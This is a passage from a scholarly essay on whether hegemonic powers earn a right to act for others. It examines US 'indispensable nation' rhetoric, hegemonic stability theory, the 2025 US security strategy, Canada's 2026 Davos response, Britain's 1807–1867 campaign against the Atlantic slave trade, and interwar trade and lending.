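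However, a joint effort can have several indispensable members. In Bosnia, by Blumenthal's own account, American diplomacy and NATO air power succeeded in combination with ground forces that Croats and Bosnians largely supplied. Every country is indispensable to a weakest-link good such as smallpox eradication. That campaign could not have succeeded without Somalia, but no one concluded that Somalia should therefore direct the world's health policy. An indispensable country has bargaining power because it can refuse to take part, but this does not give it a right to command the other members, who may be just as necessary.

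President Clinton used the phrase "indispensable nation" on 5 August 1996 in a speech about terrorism, *Remarks on International Security Issues at George Washington University*. Clinton (1996) said that at times only America could make the difference between war and peace, though it could not become the world's policeman. He added that when allies disagreed, the United States would still do what it believed was right. That morning he had signed a law penalizing foreign companies that made new investments in key sectors of Iran and Libya.

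With that law the United States went further than acting alone and in effect claimed authority over foreigners. A French oil company could now face American penalties for business that was legal in France. Clinton said he expected the allies to agree eventually. Instead, the European Union passed a law that November forbidding European companies to comply. In 1998 the Clinton administration waived the penalties for the French company Total, which was investing in Iranian gas.

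Presidents were still using the phrase decades after the Cold War ended. In his second inaugural address, in January 1997, Clinton said that America "stands alone as the world's indispensable nation." Goldgeier's *Beyond multilateralism* (2009) opens with this line. President Obama used the phrase at least twice in 2012, including in a debate with his election opponent (Common Dreams, 2014). President Biden used it again in October 2023, during the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and Boston University's *Is the United States an "Indispensable Nation" or Reckless and Misguided?* sharply criticized him for it. Harris (2022), a political scientist, argues that the idea let leaders of both parties justify intervention after the Soviet Union's collapse removed the main reason for keeping American forces around the world.

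Albright later gave the phrase a milder meaning, telling a Senate committee that "nothing about being indispensable requires us to act alone" and that alliances enhance the legitimacy of American actions (Albright 2015, *Statement of Madeleine K. Albright*). If so, American power and good intentions do not give those actions all the legitimacy they need.

### Mandelbaum's world government

Michael Mandelbaum, a foreign policy scholar at Johns Hopkins University, went further in his 2005 book *The Case for Goliath*, arguing that the United States already functions as the world's government because it supplies other countries with services that governments supply at home. The Wilson Center's *Book Launch--The Case for Goliath* summarizes these services. American troops in Europe and East Asia reassure neighbours who might otherwise arm against one another. The United States leads efforts to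 stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and its fleets keep the sea lanes open. Other countries use its currency, rely on it through the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as a lender of last resort, and sell their goods to its consumers when nobody else is buying.

The Publishers Weekly reviewer pointed out that the government Mandelbaum describes in *The Case for Goliath* has no monopoly of force, no power to tax or legislate, and no explicit consent from the governed. According to a more sympathetic review in The American Interest (2006), Mandelbaum was referring to the services the United States provides, not to any contract between it and other states. He compared the American role to that of the sun, which keeps the planets in their orbits and gives Earth the heat and light that make life possible. The comparison conveys how much others may depend on American services, but it does not show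 that they owe the United States obedience.

Mandelbaum offered a substitute for consent. Other countries complain about American power but have not formed the alliance against it that balance-of-power theories would predict. He inferred that they do not feel threatened and know that they benefit. Those that dislike a policy can also argue against it in Washington, where he thought they had plenty of chances to be "heard and heeded."

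The lack of an opposing alliance is weak evidence of consent, because resisting a hegemon is itself a public good. Suppose that resistance would cost 100 and that ten countries would each gain 30 from it. Together they would gain 300, but none would gain enough to act alone, and each would prefer that the others take the risk. They might therefore do nothing even if all ten resented the hegemon. William Wohlforth gave a related explanation in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), arguing that the American lead was so large that challenging it would have cost too much. Mandelbaum had a stronger case when he denied that the United States was an empire. In *On Not Going It Alone*, a review of Mandelbaum's book, Nye agrees that the United States had less control over other countries than Britain had at its imperial peak, although it was more powerful. But a country can have little control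 over people and still lack their consent.

Anatol Lieven, reviewing the book in The American Prospect (2005), argued that if the United States was the world's government, it was a negligent one, above all on global warming. If it could not do the job, as he thought the war in Iraq had shown, Mandelbaum's thesis was false. Lieven added that critics abroad often accepted American leadership but objected to its quality, as soldiers may accept military discipline and still fear a rash general. Mandelbaum conceded part of this, calling American energy consumption his country's worst offence of the new century because it left almost every other country more exposed to economic damage.

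He also expected foreigners neither to stop the United States nor to pay it. In a talk summarized in the Middle East Forum's *The Case for America as "Goliath"*, he said that they would go on criticizing its services and would "miss it when it is gone." He thought the danger to the American role was domestic, because the cost of pensions and health care might leave too little money for it. Even if others would miss American services, the United States need not have any claim on them, just as a town can miss a closed factory without having owed its owner more than the price of the goods.

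### Ikenberry's bargain and its critics

G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, gave weaker states a larger role in his account. In *After Victory* (2001) he asked what a state should do with its power after winning a major war. It can dominate the others, withdraw, or offer a bargain in which it accepts limits on how it uses its power and weaker states accept its leadership and rules that favour it. The leader gains an order that is easier to enforce and may outlast its dominance, while the weaker states gain some protection against being bullied or abandoned.

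Such a promise needs to be credible, since the strong state could break it later. Ikenberry thought that institutions such as NATO and the IMF helped because they committed the United States to regular procedures that would be hard to abandon. American democracy also helped, because foreign governments can see policy taking shape in Washington and lobby Congress or a friendly department to change it. This resembles Lake's exchange of order for obedience, but with more emphasis on voice. The Hoover Institution's *American Dominance of the International Order* similarly argues that the United States used its dominance to make both itself and other countries safe and prosperous.

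Having a voice in an institution gives a country less power than having a vote, and votes can be unequal. At the IMF, the United States holds about 16.5 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 percent. It is therefore the only country that can block these decisions on its own. Ikenberry's account explains why allies might prefer this arrangement to outright domination, but they are still not equal partners.

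John Mearsheimer, a realist who thinks that states chiefly pursue power and security, doubts that the institutions restrained the United States much. In *Bound to Fail* (2019) he argues that great powers write the rules of an order to suit themselves, and ignore or rewrite them when vital interests are at stake. He sees the Western order of the Cold War as a limited alliance system for competing with the Soviet Union, not as a liberal order. He argues that a liberal order became possible only after 1990, when the United States had no rival, and that its own policies then undermined it. Efforts to spread democracy led to wars and provoked nationalism, and open markets put many people out of work while helping China to grow.

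Patrick Porter argues in *The False Promise of Liberal Order* (2020) that the United States relied on coups, economic pressure and deals with dictators to maintain its position, and that these were part of how the order worked. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 covert American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. If Porter is right, a government's place in the order is poor evidence that its people agreed to the order, because the United States may have helped choose that government.

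Coercion and public benefit can also occur together. When Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt in 1956, the United States withheld support for the falling pound until Britain, a close ally, agreed to withdraw. Most members of the UN General Assembly had called for a ceasefire and withdrawal, so the United States had a better claim to be acting for others than it has had on many occasions when its allies agreed with it.

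Ikenberry conceded some of this in *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), acknowledging that American conduct in parts of Latin America and the Middle East had often been imperial. He replied that the relationships with Western Europe and Japan were different in kind, and that the order as a whole gave weaker states more say than earlier empires had. In *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War* (2017), he and Daniel Deudney rejected Mearsheimer's account of the war and blamed it mainly on a desire to preserve American dominance. If they are right, the war is stronger evidence against hegemony than against liberal rules, though those rules still failed to stop the United States from invading.

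Amitav Acharya's *The End of American World Order* (2014) raises a different objection, that the order was not global for most of its history. During much of the Cold War, the Soviet bloc and China stood outside it and India kept its distance. China and India together had more than a third of the world's people. Acharya also argues that Asian, African and Latin American states helped create rules that Western writers often credit to the United States, including those protecting newly independent countries from intervention. On his account, even a fair bargain among the United States, Western Europe and Japan could not have given the Americans standing to act for humanity.

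Ikenberry accepts that the order began as a Western one but stresses that outsiders could join and many did. China, for example, entered the World Trade Organization in 2001. A state that joins, though, agrees to the organization's rules, not to American direction. The rules are supposed to bind the United States too, but from 2017 American administrations blocked appointments to the organization's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases after December 2019. By Ikenberry's reasoning, a hegemon that escapes its own restraints gives other states less reason to accept its lead.

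### Miran's bill

In April 2025 Stephen Miran, then chairman of President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, took a more commercial view of the relationship. In remarks at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank (*CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks*), he named two global public goods that the United States provides: a security umbrella, and the dollar and US Treasury securities, which foreigners use for saving and trade. He said that China and Brazil, for example, can trade easily with each other because both can pay in dollars.

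Miran said that providing security puts American service members at risk and requires taxes to pay for them. He argued that the dollar's global role is also a burden, because foreigners who want dollars for saving and trade push up the currency's price, which makes American goods expensive abroad and imports cheap at home. He blamed this, together with unfair foreign trade barriers, for lasting trade deficits and the decline of American manufacturing, whose workforce had shrunk by more than a third from its peak and whose share of world manufacturing had fallen by 40 percent. He also held that Chinese and other foreign purchases of American mortgage debt had helped to cause the 2008 financial crisis.

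Miran argued that countries that wanted to keep these benefits should pay a fair share, and he suggested five ways to do it. They could accept American tariffs without retaliating. They could open their markets and buy more from the United States. They could spend more on defence and buy more American weapons. Their companies could build factories in America. Or they could "simply write checks to Treasury."

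Neither of the goods Miran describes is a public good in the sense used here. The United States chooses which countries to defend by treaty, and it can shut foreigners out of the dollar, as it did in 2022 when it froze the Russian central bank's reserves. Both are closer to club goods, although people outside the club also gain when its members are at peace. Miran himself objected that China should not benefit so much from a system that Americans finance, an objection that makes sense only if China can be excluded. A provider that can exclude people but chooses not to may have its own reasons, such as the profit it makes from them.

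The dollar brings such a profit, which Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, as French finance minister in the 1960s, called an "exorbitant privilege." Miran granted that foreign demand has kept American borrowing rates low. Foreigners held about 9 trillion dollars of Treasury securities in 2025, so each quarter of a percentage point off the interest rate saves American taxpayers about 22 billion dollars a year on that debt. The McKinsey Global Institute's *An Exorbitant Privilege?* (2009) weighed lower borrowing costs against the damage that a strong dollar does to exporters, and estimated a net American gain of 40 to 70 billion dollars in a normal year. The balance may have changed since then, but an honest bill would still subtract the gains, and Miran offered no calculation. He was probably right that factory towns lost heavily. But many of the gains went to other Americans, including homebuyers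 and the federal government, so Americans might owe one another part of what he wanted from foreigners.

Miran's methods of payment also fit poorly with his reason for demanding it. A country that buys an American fighter jet is paying for the jet, not for the services the United States provides to the world. The tariff revenue, he said, would help pay for tax cuts and deficit reduction in the United States. He argued that foreign exporters would bear most of the cost because they "have no choice but to export" and America is the largest consumer market. But *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (2019), by Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein, found that almost the whole cost of the first Trump administration's tariffs fell on American buyers. Even if Miran was right about who pays, a country's share would depend on how badly it needed the American market, not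 on how much it had received. That is coercive hegemony as Snidal described it. Miran also did not offer contributors any say over the services they would be financing, though countries that pay for UN peacekeeping have tended to ask for one.

### Putting down the world

The Trump administration went further that November in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), which made the protection of core national interests "the sole focus of this strategy." Other countries' affairs would concern the United States only if they directly threatened its interests. According to the strategy, earlier leaders had misjudged how long Americans would carry global burdens that seemed unconnected to their own welfare, much as Mandelbaum had feared. The days of "propping up the entire world order like Atlas" were over. Allies would take primary responsibility for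 their own regions, and NATO members had already pledged to spend 5 percent of national income on defence.

The administration planned to stay involved in the world. It still wanted open sea lanes, and it wanted American technology and standards, particularly in artificial intelligence, to "drive the world forward." It rejected global domination but offered other countries a choice between "an American-led world" and one under the influence of distant powers. It was most demanding in the Western Hemisphere, where it would stop outside competitors from owning strategically vital assets. Countries that depended most on the United States were to give American companies contracts without competition. The administration justified this pre-eminence on the grounds of American security and prosperity.

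The change looks smaller under hegemonic stability theory, in which a state with enough at stake will provide a public good whether its officials talk about humanity or core interests. The administration could fairly say that it was openly describing what its predecessors had also done. Other countries may still receive some of the same benefits.

Some of the moral claims survive an admission of self-interest better than others. The United States may still patrol an international strait, since its permission to do so never depended on noble motives, and other countries still may not mine the water. It might also be owed money for past services, because a creditor who admits he lent for profit is still owed the debt. But the admission undermines its standing to act for others. A lawyer who announces that she will settle on whatever terms suit her own interests can no longer act for her client,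 even if those terms happen to suit him too. Likewise, a government that puts its own citizens first may be doing its duty to them, but it cannot also claim to decide on behalf of people elsewhere.

A defender might answer that the role belongs to the country, so one administration cannot give it up. A later president could resume the services, but recovering other people's trust would be harder, since they would now know that the next election might end the commitment. By Lake's reasoning, they would want limits that an American president could not easily remove. The strategy offers no such limits and treats many international institutions as threats to American sovereignty. In the Western Hemisphere, the administration kept much of the hegemon's claim to direct others but no longer argued that it did so for their benefit.

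### An ally's answer

On 20 January 2026, Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, replied to this turn in American policy at the World Economic Forum in Davos. President Trump was then threatening European countries with tariffs because they opposed his wish to acquire Greenland. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) acknowledged that "American hegemony, in particular, helped provide public goods," and listed open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and support for settling disputes. Canada had prospered under that order, he said, but "this bargain no longer works" because great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains to force others to comply.

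Carney borrowed an example from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, in which a greengrocer puts a communist slogan in his shop window to avoid trouble. Carney said Canada and other allies had behaved similarly. They knew that the strongest states exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them and that trade rules applied unequally, but they praised the order anyway and largely kept quiet about these problems.

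This testimony weakens Mandelbaum's inference from the lack of opposition, because an allied leader was saying that his country's outward support had concealed private doubts. But it also suggests that Canada accepted its benefits, by Simmons's test, rather than merely receiving them, because its government knew where they came from, thought them worth the burdens that came with them and joined the institutions that supplied them. An American could therefore reasonably ask a larger contribution of Canada than of a farmer in Senegal. Carney was already doubling defence spending, as Miran had urged allies to do, but he had also joined a European arms-buying scheme, so Canada would pay more of the cost without following American directions on how to spend the money.

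Trump replied at Davos the next day that Canada got many things free from the United States and ought to be grateful. "Canada lives because of the United States," he said. Carney answered at home that Canada thrives because its people are Canadian. A few days later Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a trade deal with China. Gratitude might give Canada a reason to help the United States or to criticize it politely, but it is hard to see how it could oblige Canada to let Washington choose its trading partners. The threat supported Carney's complaint that great powers were using trade to make others obey. He had warned that "hegemons cannot continually monetize their relationships" because allies would look for other suppliers.

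Finding them will be difficult. About three-quarters of Canada's exports of goods went to the United States in 2024, and no group of middle powers could soon replace the American navy or the dollar. Carney proposed different coalitions for different problems, such as buyers' clubs for critical minerals and cooperation among democracies on artificial intelligence. Such coalitions can provide public goods because partners can share a cost that none of them would pay alone. But each additional partner a coalition needs may hold back and let the others pay. Carney acknowledged that independence costs money, but argued that countries would spend less by building their defences together than by building them separately.

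## Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade

From 1807 to 1867 Britain tried to stop ships of every nation from carrying enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. The services that Mandelbaum and Miran credited to the United States also brought that country trade, security or cheap credit, whereas Britain lost money on its campaign, and most of the people it helped were foreigners who could do nothing for it in return. If a hegemon can earn a right to act for others by serving them, Britain has a better claim than most.

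Unlike an asteroid mission, the campaign protected people from a wrong that other people were committing. A bystander may pull a kidnapper off his victim without first asking whether everyone agrees. The harder questions were whether British officers had the right to board other countries' ships to stop the trade, and who would decide what happened to the people they found.

### The 1807 act and the first seizures

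Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half the world's sugar. Parliament rejected several motions to abolish the trade in those years. In 1806 abolitionists proposed a narrower bill as a war measure, to ban supplying slaves to the colonies of France and its allies. It passed, and the next year Parliament banned British subjects from the trade altogether. Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, explains that the ban gave Britain an interest in stopping foreign slavers too, because the trade would otherwise move to other flags and rival sugar colonies would go on receiving workers that British colonies could not get. British planters had fought the 1807 act, but they soon supported action against the slavers who supplied their competitors.

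The Napoleonic Wars gave the British navy its first means of stopping foreign slave ships. Its warships could lawfully search neutral ships for enemy goods during the wars, and officers used this right to look for slaves. In 1808 a British warship captured the *Amedie*, an American ship taking 105 people to Cuba. British appeal judges upheld the capture because the owner could not show that his own country's law allowed the trade, which the United States had just banned.

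Officers brought many of the captured ships to Freetown in Sierra Leone, a colony that abolitionists had founded for freed slaves. *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone* (Helfman 2006) describes how the court's chief judge, Robert Thorpe, stretched British powers to condemn foreign slave ships. An agent for shipowners in Havana counted more than 200 Spanish ships lost this way. Captors collected a bounty for the people they brought in, and a ring of Freetown merchants seems to have rigged the auctions of the ships. Under the 1807 act, officials could put the Africans found aboard in the army or navy, or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years. Thorpe protested that an act meant to abolish slavery had created "involuntary servitude for life." Britain later paid £400,000 to Spain and £300,000 to Portugal as compensation for the seizures, in return for promises to end or limit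 their slave trade.

### *Le Louis*

The peace of 1815 ended the wartime right of search. The following March, the British cutter *Queen Charlotte* nevertheless captured a French ship, *Le Louis*, off what is now Liberia. According to the High Court of Admiralty's law report, *Le Louis*, the crew had bargained for twelve slaves but had not yet taken them aboard. They fought back and killed eight of the British; three Frenchmen also died. The court at Freetown condemned the ship, and its owners appealed to London.

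The Crown's lawyers argued that France had already agreed to abolish the trade, and that the owners came to court with hands "stained with blood." The owners' lawyer replied that the French had defended themselves against a British attack. *The 'melancholy transaction'. Judging slavery and piracy in 1817* describes the judge, Sir William Scott, as a convinced abolitionist, but he ruled for the owners on 15 December 1817.

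Scott reasoned that because states are equal, they have the same right to sail the open sea. In peacetime a warship may therefore stop a foreign merchant ship only if it is a pirate or if its government has agreed to such searches. Slave traders were not pirates in law, because pirates attack the ships and coasts of every country. France had refused to allow searches, and Scott found no proof that French law had banned the trade when the *Queen Charlotte* captured the ship. He said a country could not assume rights it did not have "merely because she means to apply them to a laudable purpose." Britain therefore had to give the ship back.

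Scott did not dispute that the trade was evil or that Britain meant well, but he held that neither fact gave a British officer authority over a French captain, or even permission to board his ship. His ruling settled only the law, which slave-trading states had made. Eight years later, in *The Antelope*, the American chief justice John Marshall acknowledged that the trade violated natural law but wrote that it remained lawful for countries that had not banned it, because the law of nations rested on general consent. Nobody had asked the people being sold for their consent. "Russia and Geneva have equal rights," Marshall added, so neither could make rules for the other. The United States appeared in the case as guardian of the Africans found aboard the *Antelope*, but the Supreme Court still let Spanish claimants recover some of them as property.

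### Treaties and mixed courts

Britain had already begun to ask other countries for permission to search their ships. Portugal and Spain signed treaties in July and September 1817, and the Netherlands followed in 1818. Each treaty allowed either country's warships to search the other's merchant ships for slaves. The captor then took the ship to a mixed court with one judge from each country. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose which country's arbitrator would settle the matter. Nobody could appeal the court's decision. The judges could confiscate the ship and free the enslaved people aboard, but they had to hand the captain and crew to their own government for trial.

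Martinez calls the mixed courts the first international human rights courts. They heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people. The courts in Freetown heard most of the cases. According to the *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1845*, they had by then condemned 501 of the 528 ships brought before them and freed 64,625 people.

*International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition* is less hopeful about the courts, because they freed people only if the navy had captured the ship lawfully, not because people have a right to be free. One case it examines is that of the *Maria da Gloria*, which a British warship captured near Rio de Janeiro in 1833 with several hundred Africans aboard. The navy sent the ship back across the Atlantic to Freetown. The judges there found that it was Portuguese and that the navy had taken it south of the equator, where the treaty with Portugal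 did not apply. They returned it to its owner, and the surviving captives crossed the ocean again to slavery in Brazil.

Slavers also learned to change flags. The United States had banned slave imports from 1808 but would not let British officers search American ships, so traders from other countries flew the American flag. Suppressing the trade at sea was partly a weakest-link problem, because if the navy could not search ships under one flag, that flag might protect slavers of every nation. Under early treaties, courts also could not condemn a ship with no captives aboard, even if it carried shackles and a slave deck. Spain agreed to change this rule only in 1835.

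### Force against Portugal and Brazil

Portugal refused to sign an effective treaty against the slave trade, so in 1839 Parliament authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent. Portugal signed such a treaty in 1842.

Brazil had promised in 1826 that within a few years Britain and Brazil would treat slave trading by Brazilians as piracy. In 1845 Brazil ended its agreement to searches and mixed courts. Lord Aberdeen, the British foreign secretary, responded with an act under which British courts alone would judge captured Brazilian slavers. The act's preamble, printed in *Legislation on the slave trade*, relies on the 1826 promise in an attempt to fit the exception Scott had allowed. But Brazil could reasonably answer that agreeing to call its traders pirates did not mean agreeing to let Britain try them alone indefinitely. *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act*, a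 chapter of Leslie Bethell's history of the Brazilian trade, credits Aberdeen with caring more than his predecessor, Lord Palmerston, about "at least the façade of legality."

In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and sent parties ashore. That September Brazil passed its own law against the trade, and this time it enforced the ban. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes the patrols before then as only modestly successful and credits the Brazilian law with making the big difference. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the law itself to British coercion. Both could be right, since the attacks made it harder for Brazil's government to keep delaying, but Brazilian officials could police the plantations and beaches of a country that size in a way that a naval squadron could not.

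### Benefits and costs

The navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution. Kaufmann and Pape's figures imply that slavers shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone, or fourteen for every person the navy freed in the whole campaign. Captives could also die after the navy seized their ship. The Sierra Leone report mentions four ships in the Brazilian trade that were carrying 2,829 people when the navy captured them, of whom only 2,032 lived to be freed.

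The campaign did more good by hastening the end of the trade than by freeing captives at sea. In the late 1840s, ships were still carrying more than 78,000 enslaved people a year from West Africa. At that rate, ending the trade two years sooner would have spared more people than the patrols freed in sixty years. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with eliminating about 80 percent of the trade, though that figure depends on counting Brazil's and Cuba's bans as British achievements.

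About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly of disease. At its height, more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's ships were on patrol. Kaufmann and Pape added up eight kinds of loss and estimated the economic cost at about 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years.

| Loss to Britain, 1808–67 | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |
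| Compensation to slave owners at emancipation | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

These losses add up to 1.95 percent, but Kaufmann and Pape print a total of 1.78. The difference equals the loss of exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies sold to slave traders. On either total, the estimate is good evidence that Britain was not simply pursuing profit, but it does not show what the rest of the world might owe Britain. Suppression itself accounts for only 0.05 percent, about a thirty-sixth of the printed total. Most of the rest is money that Britons no longer made from slavery, and giving up wrongful gains does not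 entitle anyone to compensation. The £20 million paid in compensation at emancipation went to the owners, not to the people they had enslaved.

The historian David Eltis, whom Martinez cites, found that the direct cost of Britain's suppression campaign between 1816 and 1862 roughly equalled British profits from the slave trade between 1761 and 1807. Britain's part in the trade did not disqualify it from acting, since those who help commit a wrong may have a stronger duty than others to stop it. But any repayment was owed to Africans.

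Kaufmann and Pape trace Britain's persistence to its domestic politics. The movement's core was Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as part of a wider corruption endangering the nation's soul. After the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about a fifth of voters, and elections were close enough that neither party wanted to lose them. The people the campaign was meant to protect had no such influence. In 1846 Parliament gave British consumers cheaper sugar by ending the duties that favoured British colonies, and demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil rose.

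### Objections from other countries

Many people in France and the United States suspected that Britain was using the slave trade as an excuse to control the seas. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but British seizures of French ships caused such anger that Britain had to accept the agreement's suspension in 1845. Several French newspapers warned that in a war Britain would stir up slave revolts in French colonies. Americans remembered how British officers had taken sailors off their ships before the War of 1812. In 1841 Britain claimed a right to board ships flying the American flag, only to check that they were entitled to it. The claim was modest, because so many foreign slavers used that flag, but the Americans objected fiercely and Britain backed down. It backed down to them again in Cuban waters in 1858.

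Britain sent warships to burn slave ships in Brazilian harbours, but never in New York's. Brazil had a much larger slave trade than the United States by 1850, but it was also a much weaker country. In 1845 William Hutt, a member of Parliament, asked how Britons would feel if American or Russian warships chased and burned British smuggling ships.

Kaufmann and Pape found little basis for suspicions about Britain's motives. The West African naval bases lay far from the main sea routes, and the hoped-for growth in other trade with Africa did not come. But a government could believe Britain was sincere and still refuse the British navy a general right to stop ships, because a later British government might use it for other purposes.

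In Lagos, now part of Nigeria, the campaign led to conquest. The British navy attacked the town in 1851 and replaced its ruler, Kosoko, with a rival, Akitoye, who promised to stop exporting slaves. In 1861 British officials, backed by a warship, pressed Akitoye's son Dosunmu to sign the town over to Queen Victoria. The treaty listed ending the slave trade as one of its purposes. By then Brazil had been closed to slavers for a decade, and the trade to Cuba would end within a few years. Kaufmann and Pape describe Lagos as the first of the stations with significant economic potential. A right to stop slave ships from leaving the port would not have given Britain a right to govern the people who lived there.

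### Acting for people who could not consent

The best reply to Scott is that his rule protected states, which could consent to a search or refuse it, but not the people in the hold, who had no state to speak for them and some of whom had been sold by African rulers. Waiting for treaties also let slavers keep shipping about a thousand people a week. When a captive would obviously want to be rescued, a rescuer has more reason to act on that wish than to respect the objections of the captor's government. Like the necessity argument, this supports permission to act, and also a claim that others should not interfere.

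Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade does not support the claim that hegemons have a special right to act for humanity. Haitian warships also stopped slave ships bound for Cuba and freed the people aboard, as Ada Ferrer describes in *Haiti, Free Soil, and Antislavery in the Revolutionary Atlantic* (2012). Haiti was a small country with no claim to lead the world, and it had as much right to do this as Britain.

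The presumption that captives would consent also covers only their release. It did not entitle British officials to decide that a freed man should serve fourteen years as an apprentice or join the army, since they could have asked him once he was ashore.

The treaties gave British officers an authority over foreign captains that the navy alone could not, because the captains' own governments had ordered them to submit to a search. The right of search was mutual, so Britain accepted for its own ships the rule it wanted for others. A foreign judge could check officers who earned bounties from their captures. The rulings were final, whereas Britain had paid Spain and Portugal £700,000 over its earlier seizures. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) counts the resulting network of treaties among the first to enforce an agreed humanitarian rule by military means.

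Some states consented under pressure. Portugal signed its treaty in 1842, after the British navy had searched Portuguese ships for three years without one, so its signature is weak evidence that it accepted British leadership. Martinez concludes that neither force nor law would have been enough alone, and Brazil's later history supports her.

British force had failed with the United States, though. Washington agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, when Abraham Lincoln's government was at war with the slave states that had long dominated American policy on the subject. Cuba, the last large market, banned slave imports in 1867.

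## Open markets and emergency lending, from the 1930s to 2020

While its navy was hunting slave ships, Britain was cutting tariffs and lending abroad on a scale no other country could match. Hegemonic stability theorists consider this open economy Britain's main service to the world, and hold that the United States took over after 1945. An open economy could have benefited far more people than any naval patrol. But a hegemon deserves credit only if it supplied the open economy and the world would not have had one otherwise.

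### The Depression

Kindleberger built his case on the slump of the 1930s. American investors had financed much of the world's trade and debt in the 1920s, but they cut back their foreign lending from 1928, when the Wall Street boom offered better returns. Countries that depended on exporting wheat, coffee or wool lost access to loans just as prices were falling. In 1930 Congress passed the Smoot-Hawley tariff, and other governments raised their own tariffs. Kindleberger charted the resulting decline in trade month by month. The imports of 75 countries fell from about $3 billion in January 1929 to $1 billion in January 1933, partly because prices had collapsed.

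The banking panic of 1931 began in Vienna, a fairly small financial centre, when Austria's largest bank got into trouble. As Eichengreen and DeLong explain, German banks had deposits in Vienna, and London merchant banks had lent to German firms. Investors elsewhere could not tell which banks had similar losses. By September Britain had to stop exchanging pounds for gold.

Kindleberger argued that a leading country could have slowed the slump by keeping its market open, continuing to lend, or supplying cash in the panic, but that no country did. In the 1986 edition of his book, he added two more tasks, policing exchange rates and coordinating national economic policies. A rich country can decide by itself to buy goods or lend money, but it can coordinate policies only if other governments agree to change theirs.

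In *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, Eichengreen (1987) doubts that a dominant lender would have saved the pound. Britain borrowed 650 million dollars in New York and Paris with little delay, and countries under pressure received about a billion in all, roughly a tenth of the world's short-term international debt. Several creditors put up the money together. A bigger loan might have saved the pound if investors had merely panicked, but it would have had to be enormous even by the standards of Britain before 1914 or the United States after 1944. If they had good reason to doubt the pound, more lending would only have delayed its fall.

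Eichengreen finds the argument more convincing on gold. Between 1928 and 1932 France raised its share of the world's monetary gold from 13 to 28 percent, and by the end of 1932 France and the United States held nearly 63 percent between them. A central bank attracts gold by offering higher interest rates than its rivals. When they all raised rates, none gained an advantage, and borrowing became more expensive for businesses everywhere. Before 1914 the other central banks had mostly followed the Bank of England, which set its rate with their reactions in mind. After the war no central bank played that role. Eichengreen considers this the strongest evidence that a hegemon matters, though the central banks could also have solved the problem by agreeing to lower their rates together.

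### Testing the theory on trade

In his 1976 article, Krasner divided the years from 1820 into six periods. He judged how open trade was in each period by tariff levels, the ratio of trade to national income, and how much rich countries traded within blocs that included their poorer dependants. He then compared openness with the leading state's size, income per person, trade and foreign investment.

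| Period | World trade | Leading state's share of trade, as a multiple of the next largest | Does the theory fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Opening | Britain: 2.01 in 1860 | Yes |
| 1879–1900 | Closing slightly | Britain: 2.22 in 1880, 2.17 in 1890 | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Opening | Britain: 1.20 in 1913 | No |
| 1919–1939 | Closing | United States: 1.26 in 1928 | No |
| 1945–1960 | Opening | United States: 2.15 in 1958 | Yes |
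| 1960 to early 1970s | Still opening | United States: 1.18 in 1973 | No |

Krasner himself finds that the theory explains half the periods he studied. It also fits 1879–1900 less well than it seems to, because Britain's lead in trade had hardly slipped when Germany, France and others raised tariffs against cheap American grain, although its lead in income per person had shrunk from 30 percent to 5 percent. Between the wars, the United States had by far the largest economy in the world but still led the move to higher tariffs.

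Krasner argued that these mismatches arose because policy lagged behind changes in power. Free trade had strengthened the bankers of the City of London and weakened the farmers who might have opposed it, so the policy outlived British dominance. In the United States, a century of protection had built up industries that depended on tariffs, and Congress listened to almost any of them that asked for more. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because without a limit on the length of the lag, supporters can use it to explain almost any mismatch. Webb and Krasner admitted in 1989 that nobody had yet systematically analysed how long such lags should last.

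McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, examined whether Britain rewarded governments that cut tariffs and punished those that raised them, as it should have if it was keeping the trading system open. He concluded that it generally did not. A history of British commercial policy that he used contained one clear example of Britain threatening a country over tariffs. In 1836, Britain warned Portugal that higher tariffs might make Britain "extremely indifferent" to Portuguese security, but Portugal raised them anyway.

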